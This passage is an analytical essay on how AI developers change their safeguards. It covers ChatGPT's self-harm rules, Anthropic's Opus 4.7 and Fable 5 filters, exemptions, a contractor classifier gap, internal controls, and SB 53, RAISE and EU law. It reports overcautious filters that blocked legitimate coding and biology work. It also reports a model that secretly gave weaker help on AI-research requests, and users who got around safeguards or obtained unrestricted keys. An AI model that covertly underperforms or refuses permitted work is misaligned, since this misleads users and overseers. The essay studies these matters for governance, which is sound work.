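According to the complaint, OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told the model to refuse conversations about suicide and self-harm. In May 2024, days before GPT-4o came out, new guidelines told it to give users space to feel heard, point them to help, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the family says, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked the model only to take care in risky situations. The family attributes these changes to a wish to keep users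 engaged. They say their son went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, and that the share of his messages with self-harm language rose about tenfold.

OpenAI denied in November 2025 that it had caused the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms by using it without a parent's consent and by getting around its protections. The last point is an awkward defence, since a safeguard that fails when a distressed teenager pushes against it gives him little protection.

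The sequence of rules does not clearly show whether protection fell. Crisis counsellors generally try to keep a suicidal person talking, and a flat refusal may leave someone alone at the worst moment, so a change from refusing to listening could be a correction. But the change also makes the model's behaviour over a long conversation far more important, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. Microsoft had dealt with a milder form of this problem by cutting conversations off.

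Comparing how at-risk users fared under the old and new rules would show whether the change was a correction or a concession to user pressure, but neither side has published such a comparison. The public documents also don't show who approved the new wording or why, although a court can order OpenAI to hand over records that do.

### The plan to relax limits for adults

OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's restrictions after these events, and adults without mental health problems complained that it had become less useful and less enjoyable. On 14 October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with them on X. He wrote that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could now relax most of the restrictions. He added that in December it would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. His announcement doesn't show whether he made the decision alone.

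OpenAI published some evidence 13 days later. It reported that its newest model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. This is the right kind of measurement because it shows how often the safeguard fails as well as how often it annoys people. The remaining 9% still matters at ChatGPT's size. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Because the test used hard cases, its 9% failure rate can't be applied directly to those 1.2 million people.

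The self-harm scores were also of little use for judging the risk of erotica, which was mainly that children would get through the age check. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age-estimation system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. The company's outside advisers on wellbeing objected to the plan too.

OpenAI missed its December launch date and its next target, the first quarter of 2026. In March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. Its public promise to loosen a safeguard was about as easy to drop as a promise to keep one. Under the economic models, users who had come to expect the concession would resent losing it, but any resentment was evidently not enough to make OpenAI go ahead.

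### Complaints about the Opus 4.7 filter

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with new filters that blocked requests for high-risk hacking help. Users complained, but Anthropic did not loosen the filters, at least for some time. The company said it would use what it learned from the filters to prepare for a general release of its stronger Mythos models, so Opus 4.7 customers were also testing them for a later product.

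SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* (2026) describes blocks on ordinary software development, structural biology work and teaching material for cybersecurity courses. Claude also refused prompts in Russian. Some customers whom Anthropic had exempted for security work found that the filter didn't recognise their exemption when they used the company's API.

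Users posted just over 30 of these complaints in April on the public page for reporting problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That is more than in earlier months but very few compared with the number of people using the tool, and it doesn't give a false positive rate. A better-informed source is a support reply in the thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, on the forum of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies. The reply confirmed that the filters were noticeably stricter than in Opus 4.6 and were blocking a lot of legitimate code. It also suggested switching to a model from OpenAI or Google, or to an older Anthropic model, which takes a few seconds in such an editor.

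Yet Anthropic's next big release, Fable 5, had even stricter safeguards. When it launched the model in June, Anthropic described them as "stricter than would be ideal" and said it aimed to reduce false positives after launch.

Anthropic has relied heavily on exemptions for security work. *Real-time cyber safeguards* sets out tiers of access for defenders. The widest tier has no default limit on the number of approved users, while the two tiers for organisations allow up to 75 and up to 25. All of them prohibit some activity, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data. The numerical limits work like a cap on how far a safeguard can be loosened. Reviewers can choose whom to approve within an organisation, but a long run of reasonable-looking approvals can't produce a list of thousands, as it did at Facebook and still could in the widest tier.

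### Fable 5's hidden restriction

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Readers of its 319-page safety document found that the model would give weaker help with some requests related to developing advanced AI, without telling the user. The company ended this secrecy the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," an unnamed spokesperson told reporters, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). From that week, the company would send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tell users when it did so.

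*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the restriction. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so it has to be robust, and robust safeguards take time to build. An invisible safeguard can target a narrower set of requests because users don't know when they have triggered it. Anthropic had wanted to ship quickly with few false positives, and hiding the restriction made that possible. Making it visible therefore led to more mistaken blocks.

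Pressure from users led to a safeguard that blocked more harmless requests, whereas such pressure is usually said to loosen safeguards. The change may have weakened protection slightly by letting people probe the filter, or strengthened it by blocking a wider range of requests. Anthropic published nothing that would settle which. It had learned in one day how much people minded being misled, but nobody had learned anything about the danger in that time, so the change plainly wasn't a response to new evidence about danger.

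Critics also wanted Anthropic to remove the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic feared AI speeding up AI research, it should stop using its best model for that purpose and let everyone else have it. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought dropping the whole category of refusals would have been much better. Anthropic kept the restriction, citing its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing AI systems, and the risk that foreign adversaries would catch up with the United States.

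Those reasons make the case hard to judge. A person who thinks AI research by outsiders is dangerous will see a safeguard that survived pressure, while Howard would see a company protecting its lead. Angry users got a filter changed in about a day, much faster than the year Holden Karnofsky needed to get Anthropic's safety framework rewritten.

### The August update to the biology filter

Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions in Fable 5 because its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and its classifier couldn't yet separate dangerous requests from harmless ones very well. Anthropic wrote that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. The strict filter let it sell Fable 5 to everyone else in the meantime.

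Pressure to narrow the filter came from users and probably from the market. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the interventions as a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, said that his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions. His account is one of the few public signs of customers leaving over safeguards, but his business benefits when customers use several models.

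On 7 August Anthropic announced the retrained classifier, which sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. In September it followed with changes that would reduce cybersecurity interventions per session by roughly 60% for some users. Anthropic didn't say in the biology announcement who approved the new rules.

The announcement does not include the share of harmful requests caught before or after the update. The company still routes professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so it seems to have given up only part of its safety margin.

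However, the margin helped guard against disguised requests. Anthropic explains that sophisticated attackers present dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and a well-disguised request will tend to fall within the margin. Narrowing it is safe only if the classifier has become better at recognising disguises. Anthropic says the classifier now distinguishes subtle differences better, which is plausible given the retraining, but a catch rate for disguised requests would have tested the claim. Publishing that rate wouldn't have told attackers how to get past the filter, though a low number might have encouraged them to try.

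Erosion probably doesn't explain this update. Anthropic had said at launch that the filter was too strict and that the company would reduce false positives, so the people in charge had probably approved most of this change before any user complained. The early announcement also fits the models in which advance notice removes the temptation to surprise. However, Anthropic didn't say how far it would loosen the filter.

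### Three versions of the rule on campaigning

A better candidate for erosion is a prohibition in Anthropic's usage policy, because it shrank twice in a little over two years.

| Policy in force from | What it banned in politics |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Promoting any candidate, party or issue; lobbying; targeted campaigns |
| September 2025 | Deceptive or disruptive activity; voter and campaign targeting |
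| November 2026 | Deceptive activity, without a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting |

Anthropic at first banned customers from using Claude to ask for votes or donations, or to lobby an official about a bill. Anthropic (2024) noted that the 2024 US election cycle was the first in which generative AI was widely available, and a company facing a new risk has reason to start strict. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* later narrowed the ban because users said it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing.

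Anthropic next lifted its blanket ban on personalised targeting by campaigns and removed journalism from its list of high-risk uses, according to Rijo (2026), whose article *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* appeared on the day the new policy took effect. Anthropic said in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, that it revises the policy each year in response to its models' abilities and its customers' feedback.

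Reporters disagreed about the direction of the change. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, reported that Anthropic was tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms. The policy did have a new section on deceptive campaigns, which covers fake accounts and fabricated news sites whether their purpose is political or commercial. But Anthropic explained that it had already prohibited this activity and was gathering scattered rules into one place. Ending the targeting ban, by contrast, allows something the previous version prohibited.

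Some evidence supports the company. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% of them, or around five, were requests that broke its election rules. But the sample comes from Anthropic's consumer app, and a campaign that wanted to write to a million voters individually would more likely connect its own software to Claude. People also ask less often for things they know a company forbids, so a low count under a ban is weak evidence about what will happen without one.

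Anthropic seems to have timed the change with some care. The new rule took effect on 12 November, five weeks after the announcement, so customers had notice. The midterm elections had been held nine days earlier, so no campaign could use the rule in that vote, and Anthropic has until the next national election to see what customers do.

It is unclear whether the people who wrote the 2024 ban would have accepted the 2026 rule in one step. They might have, after seeing two elections pass without the widespread AI manipulation that many people feared. But each revision started from the previous one, and customer feedback pushed in the same direction both times.

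Such changes follow a much simpler procedure than changes to the safety framework, which need the board's approval. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) makes its Safeguards Team responsible for enforcing the rules and says the company will update them as technology and risks evolve. It doesn't say whether an individual or a committee decides on updates.

### A loosening that nobody asked for

The largest documented lapse in any of these safeguards involved chats by Anthropic's contractors and was unrelated to complaints. Anthropic pays these people, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate their answers. In its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, the company disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when it first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor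 chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the lapse covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges over eleven months.

The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the staff who review suspicious conversations saw none of this traffic. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate fixed answers. Vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them, and many vendors' checks couldn't have kept out even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic conceded that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

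In effect, 50,000 people had an exemption without the manual vetting that Anthropic requires of exempted customers, because none of them had applied.

After finding the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to review everything that people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately attack a model to test it, which left 62. The review is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on one model's ability to recognise disguised requests, an ability that Anthropic's classifiers had lacked when Fable 5 came out.

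Protection clearly fell, no new evidence justified the drop, and it is hard to imagine the company's leaders approving it at any point. The safeguard had a gap from its first day, so this wasn't erosion, which happens in a series of steps. Economic models of temptation don't apply to such a case, and promises wouldn't help, because a rule can't restrain a developer that believes it is already complying.

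Users complained quickly about wrongful blocks but not about missing ones. In April 2026, users of Opus 4.7 noticed within days that its new filter was blocking harmless requests. The gap, which lasted until that same month, had drawn no complaints in eleven months, as one would expect when the only people who could see it were getting fuller answers because of it.

### Who decided, and how the cases compare

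| Change | Who decided | Did protection fall? | New evidence? | Acceptable all at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat caps raised, 2023 | Not public; Parakhin announced increases | Unclear | Experience with shorter chats, unpublished | No, in February 2023 |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Not public | Yes | Users' approval, against testers' doubts | Yes, but reversed in days |
| Self-harm rules, 2024–2025 | Not public | Disputed | None published | Unclear |
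| Limits for adults, planned 2025 | Not public; Altman announced the plan | No, the erotica plan was shelved | Better scores on self-harm, little on age checks | Yes, then no |
| Opus 4.7 filter, April 2026 | Not public | No, it became stricter | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Fable 5 restriction made visible, June 2026 | Not public | Probably not by much | Only about users' reactions | Yes |
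| Biology filter narrowed, August 2026 | Not public | Unknown without a catch rate | A retrained classifier | Probably |
| Ban on vote targeting ended, November 2026 | Not public | On paper, yes | Two years of elections | Unclear |
| Contractor gap, 2025–2026 | Possibly nobody | Yes | None | Almost certainly not |

The second column shows a serious gap in the record. Companies announce these changes as "we" or through a spokesperson, so an outsider can't tell whether a product manager changed a setting in an afternoon or a committee spent a month on it. That difference is central to the argument between rules and discretion. None of these nine cases makes clear which kind of decision it was, so readers can't use them to tell whether case-by-case decisions lead to more loosening than committee decisions.

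None of the nine cases is a clear example of erosion. The Bing caps and the campaign rules fit the pattern, but in each case the developer could plausibly have started strict and loosened the safeguard as it learned more. The nine cases therefore support the theory less than the examples of the shuttle and the Fed under Nixon might lead one to expect.

### The cases that never become public

The nine public cases are a poor sample of the requests developers receive. When a developer refuses a large customer's request to relax a filter, neither side has much reason to disclose it. If the developer agrees, it may grant the exemption privately. Cases become public mostly when users can see the result for themselves or when the case embarrasses someone.

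Suppose that a developer receives 100 demands to loosen a safeguard in a year, grants 20 and refuses 80. If the press reports ten of the changes but only two of the refusals, readers will conclude that pressure works 83% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. They will also underestimate how often the company has given way, because the other ten changes went unreported.

Developers also tighten safeguards, but this gets less attention. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reported new restrictions, along with complaints that Opus 5.5 was blocking people who wanted to reverse-engineer software. A list of cases chosen because users had pushed for more freedom will include few like this.

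Most of the evidence here also comes from one company, Anthropic, which publishes long safety documents. Its own policy requires it to issue regular risk reports, and without that requirement the contractor gap might well have stayed private. A rival with the same fault and no such requirement would appear to have a better record. Lawsuits may reduce this imbalance a little, since the Raines and the state of California are both suing OpenAI and courts can order a company to produce its internal records. Outsiders have no comparable way to learn about an unannounced exemption that harmed nobody, or that harmed somebody who never found out.

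## Controls inside organisations on who may loosen a limit

Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 risk report that one large life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Most of Anthropic's other exemptions covered a few hundred people in total. The exception was a version of Claude for secret US government networks, which has no fixed limit on users, though all of them need a security clearance.

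Anthropic may have good reasons for each of these exemptions, but someone had to approve them, as well as each change to a cut-off. Airlines, nuclear regulators and software companies also have to let staff depart from rules, and they have tried various ways to stop those departures from accumulating.

### Keeping complaints away from the decision

Staff who handle customer complaints all day will probably come to see a safeguard mainly as a source of complaints. An organisation can therefore have a separate team, with no sales targets, decide whether to loosen it.

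The investigators of the 2003 Columbia accident recommended that NASA make an independent engineering authority the only body that could grant waivers from technical standards. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Lawrence Mulloy had no such independence when he waived his own launch constraint before the Challenger accident, because he also managed the boosters that the constraint would have grounded.

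Holden Karnofsky says Anthropic spreads many tasks across departments with different managers, including handling complaints about false positives and ruling on requests for exemptions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the company's safety framework, hears about many of these decisions. Karnofsky doesn't say whether the same people handle both the complaints and the requests.

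A separate team still depends on what others tell it. Staff who want a filter loosened can pass on their most sympathetic cases, such as a cancer researcher who can't finish a grant application. A team that never meets customers may also leave a bad safeguard in place too long. Both problems shrink if the deciding team gets a random sample of complaints and a sample of harmful requests that testers got past the filter.

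### A second approval

In 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for controlling access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An employee who needed the weights would have to give a reason and get approval, and would then receive only temporary access with as few permissions as possible. The company's safety framework has no similar rule for moving a classifier's cut-off.

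A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistake, or a favour to a friend, but only by checking the request. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, would approve 10% of the requests that deserve refusal. Two independent reviewers would let through 1%. If the second trusts the first four times out of five, they would let through 8.2%, which is only slightly better than one reviewer alone.

Staff can take a refused request to a more lenient reviewer, or split a large request into several small ones. To prevent this, a company can have the second reviewer write down a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's, and send any repeat request back to the reviewer who refused the original.

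A powerful executive could pressure both reviewers. Anthropic says in its non-binding recommendations for the industry that once AI can automate research, developers will probably need controls that stop even the chief executive from bypassing the rules on internal use.

A second approval also can't catch a loosening that nobody asked for, such as the software flag that left contractors' chats unfiltered. To prevent that, a company needs software that applies the safeguards by default. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections.

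### Exemptions that expire

An airliner can legally take off with certain faulty equipment if the item is on its minimum equipment list, which the airline writes and the regulator approves. In the United States, the list gives each item a repair deadline, so nobody has to decide how long a fault is tolerable while passengers wait at the gate. The airline must repair category B items within three days, category C items within ten and category D items within 120, not counting the day the fault is recorded. Category A items have individual deadlines. An airline's list may be stricter than the regulator's master list for that type of aircraft, but not looser.

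The operator of an American nuclear plant can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the regulator agrees not to enforce a licence requirement for a short, stated period. Suppose a plant's licence requires it to shut down if a backup generator is out of service for more than 72 hours, and the repair will take 80. Shutting down a reactor carries some risk, so waiting eight more hours may be safer. The operator has to explain what went wrong, what it will do to compensate, and why the extra time adds no net risk to the public. The regulator can still penalise the operator for whatever caused the problem.

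AI developers have no outside body that plays this role for exemptions, so the company both asks for the extra time and grants it.

Expiry dates on exemptions should prevent the kind of growth seen in Facebook's cross-check list. The usual way round an expiry date is to renew the exemption without much thought, as Mulloy did with his launch waivers.

| Policy | Exemptions in force after three years |
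|---|---|
| No expiry | 720 |
| Six months, with half renewed each time | about 236 |
| Six months, with 95% renewed each time | about 636 |

Setting an expiry date on an exemption loses most of its benefit if renewal is routine. A developer could make renewal harder by requiring the customer to justify the exemption again, assigning a different reviewer, and letting the exemption lapse if nobody renews it.

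Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who demonstrably need them, rather than to the whole organisation. The February report gives no end date for exemptions, although the company redacted some details. An employee who moves to a different job could therefore keep the exemption until somebody notices.

Expiry also limits the damage from stolen access. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses a few contractors who got hold of a key that allowed unrestricted conversations with the Mythos Preview model. He agreed with Anthropic that they were unlikely to have used it for biological weapons. A key that expired after 30 days would at least have limited how long they had access.

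Anthropic's framework calls for a "strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing changes don't significantly increase risk, but this does not apply to temporary changes, and there is no limit on how long a change can count as temporary. The company must report noteworthy deviations, whether temporary or ongoing.

### A budget for exceptions

Google uses error budgets to settle a recurring argument between staff who want to release new features and staff who want to keep the service reliable. They agree on a reliability target, for example that 99.9% of requests should succeed, and the remaining 0.1% is the error budget. A service that receives a million requests in four weeks can therefore fail 1,000 of them.

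Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) includes a sample policy for teams that have exceeded their error budget for the past four weeks. They stop releasing all changes except security patches and fixes for the most urgent problems until the service is back within its target. This gives engineers who want to release features a reason to care about reliability.

The sample policy also lets a team continue with new features if the failures weren't its fault, such as when the whole company's network went down. This exception is reasonable, but a team under pressure to release something will look hard for a way to claim it.

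The simplest version for AI safeguards would limit the total number of exemptions. If a developer allowed 500, a salesperson who wanted the 501st would have to persuade a colleague to give one up, and that colleague would have good reason to question whether the new customer needed it. The 10,000 exemptions at the life-sciences company are a limit for one customer, so they don't make customers compete in this way. A count is also crude, because it treats an intern's exemption and a virologist's as equally risky.

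A budget for missed harm would be closer to Google's but harder to measure. Suppose testers send a classifier 1,000 harmful requests and it misses 5% of them. Chance alone could easily move that figure by 1.4 percentage points in either direction, so the team would probably not detect a loosening step that raised the true rate from 5% to 5.5%. After seven steps that each raised the rate by a tenth, the true rate would be 9.7%. The team would almost certainly detect that change, but only if it compared the result with the original 5% rather than last month's figure. It would also need new test requests from time to time, since engineers can tune a classifier to pass a familiar test.

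### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

Developers hear about mistaken blocks much sooner than about harm that safeguards miss, so it makes sense to let one engineer tighten a safeguard immediately but require evidence before loosening it. The model of costly overrides led to similar advice.

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days to fix a newly discovered weakness. Before deploying a significantly changed classifier, it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty to check that the classifier is still robust. The company pays up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works on a wide range of questions, and its regular bounty programme has averaged more than 100 active testers a month. The delay before deployment is useful because testers spend it trying to break the new version. But a series of small changes could go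 untested if staff judged each one too minor to need a bounty.

Anthropic used a similar approach for some of its own training. It says it paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, built a classifier to monitor them and then restarted most of them. The rest stay paused until staff have reviewed them by hand or an updated classifier is ready.

A fixed delay is a simpler control. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities. A waiting period helps only if somebody uses the time to look for problems and has the power to extend the delay.

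The easiest way round a slow loosening process is to call the change a bug fix. Sometimes it is one, and if a model won't answer "What is protein?", users shouldn't have to wait two weeks for a correction. But whoever decides what counts as a bug fix then has much of the discretion that the delay was supposed to remove. An organisation could instead let a change through quickly only if the new classifier catches at least as many harmful requests as the old one on the same set.

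Making limits easy to tighten can also cause problems. An engineer reacting to a rumour may block a whole field of research, and the slow process for loosening limits will then keep the block in place. Emergency restrictions could lapse after a few weeks unless a second person confirms them.

### Having to explain the change

Karnofsky saw many decisions at Anthropic about granting exemptions and changing classifiers. He wrote that colleagues often pointed out that if they made a change, "we'll have to explain why" in the next update to the public safeguards report. He thought this discouraged, but did not prohibit, changes that would increase risk.

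This is first-hand evidence from someone whose job was to advise on such decisions, and the effect is plausible because people avoid choices they would be embarrassed to defend. But Karnofsky worked for Anthropic and was defending a policy that relied heavily on such reports. He didn't say how often colleagues made this objection or how often it changed the outcome, and he described no request that they refused because of it. A colleague who says "we'll have to explain why" may even be asking for help with the wording rather than objecting. A log of requests and decisions from before and after the first report would be much better evidence.

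The February 2026 report only briefly explains a change to offline monitoring, in which slower and more powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards. In 2025 Anthropic had described this monitoring as a possible way to find jailbreaks that people were using in practice. Nine months later, it reported that it had "de-emphasized" the monitoring because it hadn't found it "actionable enough to prioritize". The decision may be sound, but readers can't tell how many jailbreaks the monitoring had found or what it cost to run. The report also lists five significant changes to these protections since 2025, one of which is described only as "redacted".

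A company can meet a duty to explain with a sentence that nobody outside can check. Independent review can discourage this. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers judged that this section of the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. They thought a survey Anthropic used provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. The framework doesn't force the company to change a decision after such a review, but its staff now know that somebody may read the reasoning closely.

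Explanations are also easier to check when the old text stays available. Anthropic keeps an archive of completed or substantially changed safety goals, with the original wording and target date of each. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers changes to the safety framework since the previous report, including the revised thresholds. A similar archive of classifier settings, even if open only to outside reviewers, would let them compare today's protection with that at launch.

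### Who may change the rules, and who interprets them

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under version 3.4, the officer also approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, receives reports of policy violations, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

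Interpreting a rule requires no board vote or changelog entry. An officer who can't get a rule amended could therefore interpret it more loosely, and outsiders would see no change in the text. The officer may also be the best person to interpret the policy, since few others know both the rules and the models in such detail.

Anthropic promises to keep its biological and chemical safeguards "equally or more robust" over time, which could mean that each measure stays as strong as it was or only that the whole set does. The framework lists classifiers, access controls, bug bounties and threat intelligence among these safeguards, but doesn't mention offline monitoring, which the company had stopped emphasising by the time it made the promise. The promise also doesn't limit the number of exemptions, so Anthropic could keep its classifiers as robust as before while letting far more people work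 without them.

The officer is subject to some checks. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and they can choose to report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. At least one board member must receive any report about the officer. About once a year, an outside firm also reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it doesn't assess whether the decisions were good, so a generous reading that went through the correct steps would probably pass.

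Anthropic also doesn't have to give advance notice of an amendment, because it can publish the new text on the day it takes effect. By contrast, it gave five weeks' notice of its latest usage policy.

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* said that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would approve plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and named several internal councils as examples. Under both arrangements, a proposal goes through more than one group before a decision is made. But all these groups belong to the company that wants to release the model, and Google's wording let the company choose which council would decide.

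OpenAI's trusted-access programmes are closer to Anthropic's exemptions. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a special programme for life-science organisations. OpenAI would vet their research, biosafety and security, then reduce refusals on dual-use biology questions while still blocking help with weapons. This is safer than switching off a classifier, as long as the model can distinguish dual-use questions from requests for help with weapons. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a cybersecurity programme that relies partly on users verifying their identity. This works for far more people than manual vetting does, but verifying someone's identity reveals little about what they intend to do.

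Google has run a Trusted Tester Program for its AI co-scientist, a system that helps researchers develop hypotheses. The program controls who gets early access, which is a different decision from letting someone use a released model without its usual filters.

### One request, handled two ways

Suppose a vaccine company with 300 researchers finds that a model keeps refusing to answer its questions about how a virus enters human cells. The company asks the developer for an exemption and mentions that a rival developer has already offered one.

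If the developer relies on discretion alone, the request goes to an account manager, who will lose a bonus if the customer leaves. She asks an engineer she knows. He looks up the company, sees that it is respected, and switches off the classifier for its whole account that afternoon. His decision is reasonable given what he knows, but nobody records why he made it. Two years later, the engineer has left and the vaccine company has sold one of its laboratories, whose access still works, to a buyer that nobody at the developer has vetted.

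Now suppose the developer uses all the controls. The account manager can only forward the request to a team with no sales targets. A reviewer there asks which employees need the exemption, and the company names 40. He recommends letting them ask dual-use virology questions while the filter on weapons stays on. A second reviewer, who hasn't seen his verdict, accepts 35 and rejects five whose work doesn't involve viruses. The developer caps exemptions at 500 and has already granted 470, so 30 researchers get access and five join a waiting list. Before the exemptions begin, testers spend ten days trying to get weapons advice through the narrower filter. The exemptions end after six months. The developer's next public report includes the new total and the reason for the increase.

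The vaccine company is unhappy that it has waited three weeks for a tenth of what it asked for, and some of its researchers have started using the rival's model.

In the fourth month, a firm that monitors criminal forums finds one of the 30 access keys for sale. The engineer on duty cancels the key within an hour, without asking anyone. The scientist who held it needs two approvals to get a new one and loses nine days of work. If the chief executive had phoned both reviewers at the start and told them to approve all 300 researchers, the outcome would have depended on whether either was willing to refuse.

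## Laws that hold developers to their published rules

A chief executive who can overrule both reviewers can also change the policy they work from. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now limit that power from outside the company. Each makes it, to some degree, a legal duty for developers to follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves.

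A developer that wants to weaken a safeguard can either break its published rule or rewrite it first. Suppose its framework promises a classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests on a standard test. If staff raise the classifier's cut-off until it catches only 85%, the developer has broken its rule. But if it first revises the framework to promise 85%, or just "robust" classifiers, the same change complies with the framework. Users get the same model either way, but the legal consequences are very different.

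### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Such a company must publish, and comply with, a framework describing how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what protections it then applies. If it doesn't comply, only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

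SB 53 requires much less of a company that rewrites its framework. The company has 30 days after a "material modification" to publish the new text and a justification, so the public may not learn of a loosening until it is a month old. The act sets no standard for the justification, and no official can reject it. Clayton and Schaab's remedy depends on advance notice, whereas notice after the change can only make a company think about how its explanation will look.

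SB 53 doesn't define "material" and has no provision for assessing edits together. A company could make a dozen small edits and judge each one immaterial. It would not have to justify any of them, even if together they removed most of a protection.

Most everyday safeguards are outside the act, which covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Microsoft's caps on Bing Chat, ChatGPT's rules on self-harm and Anthropic's ban on vote targeting would not qualify. A filter against biological weapons would, but only to the extent that the developer makes a definite promise about it in its framework.

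Anthropic's contractor chats went unfiltered for a period that ended a few months after SB 53 took effect. But the act doesn't count a model as deployed when a company gives outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate it, which fairly describes what many of the contractors were doing. If the company's legal framework promised filters only on deployed models, the gap in filtering may not have broken it.

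### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives large developers the same duties to publish a framework, comply with it, and explain material changes within 30 days. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but private citizens can't sue under the Act.

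California and New York word their framework requirements slightly differently, although the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the required frameworks as identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" a list of subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A court might find that a vague document satisfies California's wording but not New York's.

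New York also has a state office that can fill gaps in its law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, gives rulemaking power to this new office within the state's financial regulator. The office could define a material change, for example by counting all edits since the framework's first version. It can also consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks, but it cannot forbid a company from weakening one.

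Both states adopted smaller penalties than legislators first proposed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier version of New York's bill allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### The European Union

The EU's Code goes further by limiting what a developer may write in its framework. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits signatories to a framework that is "at least state-of-the-art" and to keeping it so when they update it. They may release a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. If the risks stop being acceptable, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. A signatory can therefore break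 the Code by rewriting its framework to allow much weaker protection.

Signatories must also give reasons for every update, however small, and show the regulator the full text within five business days of confirming the update. The public may see only a summary. The EU's regulator therefore learns more about a loosening than California's Attorney General does, but the public may learn less than it does under California's law.

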